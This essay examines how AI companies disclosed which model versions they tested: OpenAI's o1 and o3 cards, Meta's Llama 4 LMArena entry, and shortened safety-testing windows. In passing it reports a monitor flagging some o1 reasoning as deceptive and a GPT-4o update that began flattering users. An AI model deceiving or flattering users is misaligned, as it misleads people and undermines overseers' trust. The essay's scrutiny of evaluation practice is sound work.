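Near the start of the launch-day card, OpenAI wrote that exact performance numbers for the model in production "may vary slightly", depending on things like system updates and final parameters. Most readers would take this to mean that the differences were trivial. OpenAI was more specific on page 13, where it wrote that METR had evaluated an earlier checkpoint, and on page 15, where it wrote that the dangerous-capability tests had used a "near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning one that already had its safety training.

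OpenAI disclosed that some tests had used older versions, but it did not explain how the near-final model differed from the released one. It also wrote that its testing had included "a final sweep before model launch", which is easy to misread as a sweep of the final model.

On 19 December, OpenAI (2024) added a passage headed "Scope of testing" to the web version of the card, naming two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. OpenAI had run its internal safety tests, such as those on refusals and jailbreaks, on the release version. It had used the near-final checkpoint for external red teaming and the dangerous-capability tests. Between the two, it had made the model better at following instructions and formats. OpenAI called these changes "incremental post-training improvements" to the same base model, and said it had determined that the earlier results still applied.

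A footnote mentions a third version, an improved o1 that OpenAI launched on 17 December, 12 days after the original. The card does not cover that version, which was already out when OpenAI published the correction, or any later update.

The correction also has mistakes and gaps. It says that OpenAI tested the release version of o1 when it studied the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. But in the section on those tests, OpenAI says it used about 100,000 answers from o1-preview, an earlier model in the series. It then reports that a monitor flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses" as deceptive. The correction doesn't say which version OpenAI used to test developers' custom instructions.

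OpenAI changed other parts of the card without marking the changes. The revised section on safeguards adds a mention of deliberative alignment, a method of training a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The list of references includes a paper about it that OpenAI accessed on 21 December, but the date at the top of the page is still 5 December.

### Mowshowitz's charge that the card was not about o1

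The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had raised the problem a few days before the correction in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a post on the Substack thezvi. The analyst Dylan Patel had noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on many of OpenAI's benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that some of those benchmarks had not been run on the release version. According to roon, the dangerous-capability tests had been run on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

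Mowshowitz found this alarming. The tests were supposed to check whether o1 was dangerous before its release, but OpenAI had run them on a model that its own employee described as worse. Mowshowitz sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and asked which results reflected the released model, but had not received a substantive answer two days later.

The correction confirmed that the dangerous-capability tests had used an old checkpoint, but it showed that the refusal and jailbreak tests had used the released model. Mowshowitz had assumed that these tests used the old checkpoint too, and had hoped that the released model would do better on them than the card suggested. The released o1 scored slightly lower than o1-preview on two measures. On OpenAI's harder set of refusal tests, it avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, compared with 93.4% for o1-preview. It helped with 94% of harmless requests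 that sound dangerous, compared with 97.6%.

Mowshowitz also guessed from METR's strong results that METR had tested the final o1, although the launch-day card stated otherwise. The post's title is too strong, because a good part of the card was about o1. But Mowshowitz finished a first draft before realising that the results came from different versions. If such a close reader could miss this, OpenAI should have put the information in one place at launch.

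The correction did not address another of the post's complaints. OpenAI also offered a stronger version, o1 pro, and neither of the two named checkpoints can be identified as that version. The same gap appeared with GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026.

### The "incremental change" defence

OpenAI argues that it can rely on the older results because the base model was the same and the later training only made it better at following instructions and formats. A company that restarted every test each time it adjusted a model would never finish. The argument works if the changes are too small to move the test results to the level at which the company would have acted differently.

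This is hard to judge because even incremental training can make a large difference to a test result. With 12 attempts at each puzzle in OpenAI's hacking tests, the near-final o1 solved 46% at high-school level, 13% at college level and 13% at professional level, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview. In the card, OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. It then trained o1 further to improve its instruction-following before the release.

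METR's work on o1 supports the same conclusion. METR judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model did not use its tools correctly. With a simple set-up, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the software that connects the model to its tools, partly by adding a choice among six options at each step, o1 did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. If a better set-up could raise the results that much, better instruction-following might have raised them too.

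There is also evidence on OpenAI's side. The company had rated o1-preview's hacking risk as low, even though it scored higher than the tested version of o1. If the released o1 had only matched o1-preview's scores, its rating would probably have stayed the same. This argument fails only if the released model was much more capable than o1-preview, which is possible given roon's description of it. OpenAI had also run its refusal tests on the release version, so readers didn't need to take its word that the last round of training had left those refusals intact.

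In the correction, OpenAI gave only its conclusion, without scores from a dangerous-capability test run on both checkpoints. The hacking puzzles would have been a good choice, because a computer can run them without recruiting any people. Publishing the two scores side by side would have let readers see for themselves how much the last round of training had mattered.

The argument came up again in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported on OpenAI's testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee told the newspaper that testing checkpoints still in development was bad practice. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Only OpenAI can test this claim, so it should supply the evidence.

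### How the o3-mini card handled the same problem

OpenAI did much better with its next reasoning model, o3-mini. OpenAI (2025) named both checkpoints near the front of the model's card, which it published on launch day, 31 January 2025. It had used the near-final checkpoint for red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants, and the launched version for everything else.

This is a much narrower use of the "incremental change" defence. Tests with people are slow and expensive to repeat, so it is reasonable to carry their results over when the later changes are small. OpenAI repeated the automated tests, which are cheaper. Repeating them was especially important for o3-mini, the first OpenAI model to reach "medium" risk for autonomy, because it meant that the tests behind that rating used the released version.

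Readers still need to check for differences between the tested and released models. Gray Swan opened the near-final o3-mini to public jailbreaking attempts on 4 January, almost four weeks before the launch. On average, 3.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.9% for o1. These results are useful, but a company should not present the 3.6% as the released model's score. OpenAI also kept its caveat that performance in production might vary.

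The practice was still not uniform in April 2025, when OpenAI launched o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI wrote in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* that outside assessors had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. A few paragraphs later, it specified that METR had evaluated earlier checkpoints, not the final models. For red teaming with images, OpenAI gave testers several checkpoints and combined the results, so the scores do not correspond to a single version.

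The web page for this card also has the wrong date. It gives 1 March 2024, more than a year before the launch.

### How much post-training can change safety results

OpenAI's cards contain some evidence on this. The o1 and o3-mini cards both use GPT-4o as a baseline, but OpenAI trained GPT-4o further between the two cards without changing its name. The new training covered which instructions to obey when they conflict. The system's instructions, normally set by OpenAI, come before those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's come before the user's.

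| What OpenAI tested in GPT-4o | o1 card, December 2024 | o3-mini card, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds a maths answer, as the system instructs, when a user tries to trick it | 33% | 62% |
| Does the same when the instruction comes from a developer | 58% | 67% |
| Follows the system over the user when the two conflict | 68% | 78% |
| Avoids unsafe answers on the harder refusal set | 71% | 80% |
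| Helps with harmless requests that sound dangerous | 92% | 88% |

One score almost doubled in eight weeks, so anyone judging the January product by the December figure would have been too pessimistic. But OpenAI had designed the training to raise that score, so the rise does not show that an update aimed at formatting would affect safety as much. The changes in the last two rows are harder to interpret because the new training may have contributed to them, or OpenAI may have altered the tests or updated the model in other ways.

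An update can also have effects its developer did not intend, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when a new version of GPT-4o began to flatter users.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) cites several studies that found that live models' behaviour changes over time, often without notice to users. It also cites newer work, from 2025 and 2026, on detecting from outside whether a company has changed the model behind a service. This research supports checking for changes, but it gives no general rule for how much a small round of post-training alters safety. The effect depends on the model and the training, so a company that calls a change incremental needs to measure its effect on safety.

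Abraham and Bucknall propose that a company repeat its full evaluation if an update moves benchmark scores past a set limit, significantly changes what the model refuses, or introduces a new dangerous capability. Smaller shifts in behaviour would require only updated documentation. The company would also have to disclose changes to the parts around the model, such as filters and system prompts. Their limits are only illustrative, and they acknowledge that companies might tune their models to the chosen tests. Even so, a rule like this would have required OpenAI to run at least some of the same tests on both o1 checkpoints, which would have put a number on the "incremental" change between them.

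### The two versions of o3

A mismatch can also make a released model look more capable than it is. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, about four months before it released a model under that name.

One headline result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, took part in OpenAI's announcement. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 75.7% within the foundation's usual limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

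The released model did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, so the foundation did not publish an official score. OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the two were different models. The foundation lists these differences:

- the December model handled only text, while the released one also accepts images;
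- OpenAI did not offer the public as much computing power per question as the December model had used;
- the December model's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while OpenAI had not directly trained the released model on it;
- OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products.

These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the model and how much from the computing power. The 76% and 41% scores also came from different settings, though both were called "low". The cause hardly matters to customers, however, because they could not buy the system that had scored 87.5%.

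o3's scores showed a similar gap on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In December Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 could get "over 25%", while every model then available scored below 2%. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that the released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April.

Chen had included important qualifications. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, quotes Chen saying that OpenAI had seen the result internally and "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power on each question. OpenAI's published results had also included a lower score. The report's conclusion that OpenAI had not exactly lied is fair. Many people remembered only the 25%, though Chen was describing an unreleased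 system.

The test had also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different set of problems. OpenAI's set may have had 180 problems, while Epoch AI's had 290. Epoch AI played no part in OpenAI's tests, although OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to some of the problems. Both scores are now mainly of historical interest, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 revision that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Anyone comparing a new model with o3 needs to match the version of the test as well as the version of the model.

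Testing a stronger version than the one released is a problem for an advertisement but can be an advantage for safety. If a more capable version of a model fails to help with a biological weapon, that is reassuring about a weaker one, as long as the testers tried equally hard with the stronger version. For o1, OpenAI tested for dangerous capabilities on a checkpoint that was probably weaker than the product, which is less reassuring. Only tests of the released version can establish how reliably it refuses harmful requests, because readers can't infer that from a version's strength in mathematics.

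In the same month as the o3 release, Meta faced a dispute over a special variant of Llama 4 that it had entered on a public leaderboard.

### Whether outsiders can confirm the match

Even when a company names the version it tested, customers have to trust that they are getting the same one. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall examined how far outsiders could check this at nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven services that host other companies' models.

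One rater answered 29 questions about each company, using public documents and the access that any software developer can get. The rater recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not rescore the companies from scratch. Where every company scored zero on a question, the researchers looked for counterexamples before accepting the result.

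Seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic gave the exact version it had evaluated, under a name that developers could also use to call it, and it earned only partial credit. Anthropic stated in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had run its evaluations on the final released snapshot. For some dangerous capabilities, however, it reported the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate risk, but not every score therefore describes the released model.

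None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report.

In its detailed GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports results for systems it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but developers request dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI does not state in the card which snapshot produced the results, so an outside tester who gets a different score cannot tell whether the model has changed or the original figure was wrong. A label like o1-dec5-release has the same limitation unless developers can request a model by that name.

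Chatbot users can find out even less about which model they are using. Seven of the companies offer both a chatbot and direct access for developers, and none discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is running. Even when developers select a model by name, the name may not refer to a fixed model. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases over 19 months.

The study measured what companies disclose, and Abraham and Bucknall note that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. A company could serve the same model it tested and still score zero because it didn't prove it. The totals range from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of a possible 37, and depend partly on a single rater's judgements. Meta's score is especially uncertain because access to its service was restricted for part of the study. The finding that no company offered outside confirmation is more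 reliable, since the researchers had searched for exceptions. But the standard for confirmation is demanding, as it covers the model, its system prompt and its filters.

Outsiders could rerun the published tests and compare the scores, but company terms may discourage them. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, or have broader clauses against building competing products that they might use to stop benchmarking.

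Identifying each model version by a hash, a code computed from the version's contents, solves part of the problem. The hosting service Replicate already does this. If a tester records the hash, anyone can later check whether the service is running an identical copy. A closed company could do something similar without publishing its model, though it would still have to disclose changes to any filters or instructions outside the hashed files. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies content filters to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own service for developers does not, so the same model can behave differently depending on where a customer buys it.

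## Meta's Llama 4 and the version that was ranked

Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025 with a high score on a public leaderboard. The score came from a version tuned for conversation, which Meta did not release. Unlike OpenAI, which took two weeks to explain which tests had used which version of o1, Meta mentioned the tuned version in its launch post. The dispute was over whether that mention was enough.

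### How LMArena turns votes into a ranking

LMArena runs the leaderboard, which is also called Chatbot Arena and began as a university project. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of over 3 million votes.

LMArena scores AI models with the Bradley-Terry model rather than a simple count of wins, which would favour models that faced weak opponents. This statistical method, also used to rate players in sports and online games, gives each model a score for its strength. The chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. If ties are set aside, a model that leads another by *d* points has a 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) chance of winning a vote. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes, and one with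 a 400-point lead wins about 91%. Each score has a margin of error, so LMArena can give two models the same rank when their margins overlap.

A win means only that a visitor preferred one answer to the other. Visitors often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice which model got it wrong. Length can make an answer look more thorough, headings make it easier to skim, and a friendly tone makes it more pleasant to read. These qualities can be merits in a chatbot, but they can also win votes for a model that is no more accurate than the other.

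The voters and their questions are not typical either. According to Singh and colleagues, the site's users lean towards software developers, and its limit of 12,000 characters per question rules out some longer tasks.

To see how much a company could gain by training for this audience, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, using training mixes with 0%, 30% and 70% LMArena data. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site's users, with another AI model as the judge. The copies beat an older Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The LMArena data made the model much better at answering LMArena's kind of question but did not add to its general knowledge.

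LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has no human voters and does not represent the live leaderboard. That is a fair reason not to expect gains of the same size there.

### The launch and the correction

Meta announced two models on 5 April 2025, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone who accepts the licence can download and run them. Meta said in the opening highlights of *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that Maverick offered a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (LMArena scores are still called Elo, after an older rating system.) That score put the experimental version second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

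People who tried the downloadable Maverick soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers on the leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that the ranked one was optimised for chat, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported.

LMArena responded within days, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. It said that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's rules as it expected companies to, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the listed model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, "to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to update its policies to support "fair, reproducible evaluations" and to add the released version to the leaderboard.

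LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head contests, including the questions, answers and votes. In these contests, the model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, often with emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The released version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, did much worse when LMArena ranked it. AI News reported that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which were months old. LMArena used the same method to rank both versions, so the special tuning probably accounts for most of the drop.

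Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions in benchmark tests, so that it could score well by remembering the answers. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reported that a Meta executive denied manipulating the results, and the company said it had not trained on test sets. The LMArena episode is not evidence that it had, because visitors to LMArena write their own questions and there are no set answers to memorise. A company can raise its score there by tuning the style of its model's answers.

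After leaving Meta, its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been fudged a little, and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. This is one former employee's account and goes further than anything Meta has admitted, but it fits what happened on LMArena. It is a different accusation from the one about test sets, because a company can pick the best version for each test without training any of them on the questions.

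### Whether the label was enough

Meta has a reasonable defence. The words "experimental chat version" are in the same sentence as the score, and the model's name on the leaderboard also included "Experimental". According to heise online, LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions.

But readers could not learn from the label that Meta had tuned the model to please voters or that they could not download it. "Experimental" usually suggests that a model is unfinished, and Google had used the word less than two weeks earlier for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could use. Readers could easily have assumed that Meta's experimental version was an early form of the Maverick they were about to download, and that the finished one would be at least as good.

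The rest of the passage made the misunderstanding more likely. Meta presented the score as evidence of Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, which makes sense only if both belong to the same product. Two items later in the list, Meta invited readers to download Maverick "today". Digital Watch reported that many users assumed the ranking applied to the public release.

Under the FTC's test of deception, the overall impression counts for more than the literal wording. Meta's sentence was accurate but still likely to mislead, because a developer choosing between models would reasonably have taken the 1417 as a guide to Maverick's quality, and it was a poor one. Whether Meta intended to mislead is harder to establish, since a company trying to hide the difference would probably have left out the label.

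Meta also had respectable scores for the model it was releasing. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of the published technical details, treats the 1417 as a marketing claim, separate from the results in Meta's model card. According to the card, Maverick scored 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 49.0% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta could have led with figures like these, or added that the version on LMArena was not available and the released one had not yet been ranked.

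A reader can check a claim like this by comparing the full name of the model that earned the score with the name on the download page or in the list of models that developers can call. Here the two names share only "Llama-4-Maverick". If the names don't match, the score should not count as evidence about the product until the company shows that the two versions perform alike. The released version may also have its own leaderboard entry, perhaps only some days after the launch.

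### Private testing before the launch

Three weeks after the launch, Singh and colleagues reported in a study of the leaderboard that LMArena let companies test unreleased models under code names and then publish only the scores they liked. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on LMArena and had complained that the site showed them too rarely. They disclosed this in the paper.

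To count the hidden models, the researchers ran a program that collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. It asked each pair of models "Who are you?" and recorded the answers. LMArena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the program had little effect on the rankings. If a code-named model kept naming the same company, the researchers assigned it to that company.

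"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 models on the main leaderboard to Meta and ten to Google. Another 16 from Meta appeared only on a separate leaderboard for questions about images, bringing Meta's total to 43.

These counts are estimates. A model can be wrong about who made it, and another company's model could call itself Llama if it was built on Meta's files. Seven of Meta's 27, named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, are each based on one to four answers. The researchers also chose a period just before the Llama 4 launch, when Meta had more reason than usual to test. The count could also be too low, because the program sampled only a small share of the contests and may have missed some models. The finding that Meta tested many versions is much more certain than the exact number.

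Testing many versions can raise a company's score even if they are all equally good. Each score is partly luck, and the highest of 27 has probably had good luck. After 3,000 votes, the typical error in a score is about 6.3 points. The researchers estimated the gain from picking the best of *N* versions as

√(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln *N*),

where σ_noise is that error and σ_true is how much the versions really differ in quality. For 50 identical versions, the formula gives a gain of about 18 points. If their true scores typically differ from the average by 20 points, the gain is about 59.

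The paper's figures are inconsistent. A simulation with varied models showed a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but a summary box gives about 100 points from testing 10. The detailed account supports the lower figure.

The researchers also tested this on the real leaderboard. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. The margins of error were around 20 points, so chance would produce a gap like this. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, but their margins also overlap. With only two pairs, the experiment shows that a gain is possible but not how large it usually is.

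LMArena replied that the simulation's spread of quality was arbitrary, and that the real advantage was around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It argued that any larger gain had to come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model was good. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many models as the site had room for.

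The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are close. The formula overstates the gain for small numbers of models, and an exact calculation for 50 identical versions gives about 14 points, compared with LMArena's 11. An 11-point advantage is small, since it means winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. Singh and colleagues also agree that the gain from luck shrinks as votes accumulate. The larger estimates depend on real differences between the versions, which do not shrink with more votes.

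LMArena's best argument is that choosing the version people prefer is ordinary product development. But that argument works only if the company then releases that version, and Meta released a different one. LMArena also wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with its listing of a version of Maverick that nobody could download.

Singh and colleagues did not have the private models' scores, so they could not calculate how much selection added to the 1417. They asked LMArena to publish every score and to limit private testing, for example to three models at a time. LMArena did not agree to either. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to mark its score as "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. That would correct for luck, but would not help if the ranked model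 differed from the released one.

### What Meta reported about safety

The score of 1417 measures how much people liked the answers, not whether Llama 4 would help someone build a weapon. Meta's safety claims need separate evidence, and its launch post contains little.

In the post, Meta said it had tested its models systematically and attacked them with automated and manual methods. It described a new tool, Generative Offensive Agent Testing, which imitates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation and leaves human red teamers free to look for newer problems. Meta gave no results from this work. The only figures in the post's discussion of safeguards and bias are about politics. For example, Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Fewer refusals may make it a more useful chatbot, but they don't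 measure how it handles dangerous requests.

Meta's model card covers more serious risks. A passage archived by ConductAtlas describes recurring red teaming and work with outside specialists. It lists weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), child safety and cyberattacks as areas of particular concern. The passage is mostly about Meta's methods and doesn't identify which version of Llama 4 the red teamers attacked. *AI Transparency Atlas* lists critical risks among the card's main subjects, along with energy use and compression. It ranks Meta's documentation among the more complete, but it measured coverage, not test results.

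The card is more precise about capability benchmarks and says Meta ran them on the models in bf16, a 16-bit format. Meta also released a compressed 8-bit version of Maverick that needs less memory, and said it maintained quality. The compressed model probably behaves much like the original, but people who download it are relying on benchmark results from the 16-bit version.

The ranking dispute is a good reason to ask which version Meta's safety tests covered, because training a model to please voters can also change what it refuses. The dispute does not show that Meta ran the tests on the experimental chat version or misreported them. Meta could have answered the question by naming the tested version in the card, as it did for the final round of tests on Muse Spark in 2026.

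It also matters whether the tests included Meta's protective filters. Llama Guard, which screens questions and answers, is a separate program that developers can add or leave out. A test of Maverick with the filter would be weak evidence of how the model behaves without it, and Meta did not specify in the launch post which setup it had tested.

Outsiders can download the exact files of an open-weight model and run their own safety tests, whereas Abraham and Bucknall found that no company with a hosted service let outsiders confirm which model was answering. But Meta cannot recall the files once people have copied them, so a serious problem found after the launch is much harder to fix.

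## How long testing took and who did it

Testers can have the right version of a model and still have too little time to learn much about it. Companies rarely publish the dates of their tests, so outsiders have to work out how long testing lasted from system cards, testers' statements and news reports.

### The week before GPT-4o

In its GPT-4o launch post of 13 May 2024, OpenAI wrote that more than 70 outside experts in fields such as social psychology, bias and misinformation had red-teamed the model. It also reported that GPT-4o scored no higher than "medium" in any of the four risk categories of its Preparedness Framework, after automated and human tests it ran throughout training. The post gave no dates for these tests.

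That July the Washington Post reported, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted, that testers had compressed the tests for catastrophic dangers into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party to celebrate the model.

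OpenAI did not dispute the length of the testing. A representative of the team responsible for the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but acknowledged the timing had been "squeezed". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. Held also said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

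The representative also described a good deal of preparation. In April the team had agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would release an older version of the model that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited.

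These details make the week look less reckless. OpenAI's statement that it had tested throughout training was also truthful, because the team had tested at least one earlier version. But few readers of the launch post would have guessed that the final version went through its most serious tests in a week.

The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies plan launches in advance and the employees expected the model to pass. The fallback plan is stronger evidence, because it meant a bad result could have changed which version OpenAI launched, but apparently not the date. That would have protected the public if the result was alarming, but it left the advisory group little time to deal with an unclear result.

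The 70 experts don't fill the gap, because the fields OpenAI listed have little to do with weapons or hacking. METR and Apollo Research did test GPT-4o for more serious risks, but OpenAI's card for the model shows that they did so after the text version was public.

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits have since repeated the accusation. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that the company brought the launch forward to get ahead of Google and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. Seven more suits with similar claims about the launch followed in November. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death.

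The one-week figure was public a year before the Raines sued, so the complaints don't independently confirm it. Internal records or sworn testimony would be much better evidence. Anyone citing the suits should check the court dockets, since a claim may have changed or failed after the plaintiffs filed it.

The tests that OpenAI compressed into a week were about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. A second week of them would probably have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o responds to a suicidal teenager, which is a further difficulty for the plaintiffs. Their argument is stronger if they can show that the rush also cut short other tests, or that more time would have led OpenAI to look for this kind of harm.

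### How to reconstruct a testing window

Each group of testers has its own window, so it is best to treat them separately. For each group, a reader needs to find:

1. the day it first had any version of the model, and the day it had one close to the release;
2. the day the company decided to launch or, failing that, the launch date, which makes the window look longer than it was;
3. how much of the time went on testing, and how much on fixing faults and writing up;
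4. who supplied each date.

Testing time for GPT-4o differed widely among three groups. External red teamers worked from early March until late June 2024, partly after the launch. OpenAI's own team had about a week with the final version for its dangerous-capability tests. METR and Apollo had no testing time before the text version came out. A company could quote the red teamers' figure in a launch post and leave readers thinking it applied to all the testing.

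Dates often come from anonymous sources. The Washington Post's sources feared retaliation. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to exempt workers from confidentiality agreements so they could warn the public about risks. Anonymity is therefore not a sign that a source is unreliable. But people unhappy with a process are more likely to call a reporter than people content with it, so a handful of sources may not be typical.

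These sources are most useful for facts they saw for themselves, such as when the model arrived and when the tests had to end. They are less reliable on what happened in other teams or on whether the time was sufficient, which is a judgement. The company's response can also settle many questions. OpenAI confirmed the single week, so that fact no longer depends on the three people who first reported it.

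Named critics aren't always better evidence than anonymous ones. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, described on a podcast a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February 2024, three months before the GPT-4o launch, so his remark supports the claim that OpenAI had a habit of rushing but isn't evidence about GPT-4o's testing.

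### The Financial Times report of April 2025

After GPT-4o, Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. The team's representative said they had told themselves not to do it that way again. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testing had become shorter and less thorough. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models.

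The Decoder contrasted GPT-4's six months of testing with the days given to testers of the upcoming o3 model. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

The basic claim that the windows had shrunk is credible, especially as OpenAI responded by explaining why it could work faster. The claim came from eight sources rather than three, and at least one of the eight was still testing models. The size of the reduction is harder to establish, because the six months that OpenAI had described as safety work before GPT-4's release included improving the model as well as testing it. "Days" is also vague. METR's work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days, which is short but more than twice the week that OpenAI's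 own team had for GPT-4o.

It can also be reasonable to spend less time testing a later model in a series. By 2025 OpenAI had test sets, graders and contracts with outside testers that it lacked in 2022, and it could compare o3 with o1. The opposing argument is that the newer models were more capable, so a missed danger was likely to be more serious. A fair assessment compares the time testers had with the time the necessary tests take.

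The report's more specific charge concerned fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected data. A model may do badly on a biology test because it refuses to answer or because nobody has trained it for the task. To find out what a determined expert could get the model to do, testers can fine-tune a copy on specialised material and test that copy. This takes custom datasets, computing power and outside experts.

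OpenAI had committed to tests of this kind, but according to the Financial Times it had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentions a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after fine-tuning, but gives no such results for newer models, so it was unclear how o1 or o3-mini would have done.

OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. The first point is a weak answer to a complaint about a promise, because a company can promise more than the industry requires. The missing tests mattered less for o3 than they would have for an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain without supervision. But without them, the published scores were a less reliable guide to the model's maximum capabilities.

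Later in 2025 OpenAI did run such tests on a newer model, the open-weight gpt-oss. Before releasing it, OpenAI fine-tuned copies to find out whether a malicious group could make the model highly capable in areas such as biology or hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside reviewers spent several weeks checking the methods and results. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

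### What automation can and cannot speed up

OpenAI's main defence was that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. These claims are truer for some tests than for others.

| Kind of test | What automation can speed up | What still takes people or time |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and known jailbreaks | Sending thousands of requests and grading the answers | Inventing new attacks and checking the grader's mistakes |
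| Hacking puzzles and programming tasks | Running many attempts at once | Improving the model's tools and working out why it failed |
| Tests of fine-tuned copies | Running the training and scoring the results | Collecting specialised data and choosing realistic tasks |
| Experts' judgement of how much a model helps | Recording and sorting their answers | Finding the experts and letting them work through their own scenarios |
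| Long tasks that a model does alone | Running several copies side by side | Waiting for each task to finish and reviewing what the model did |

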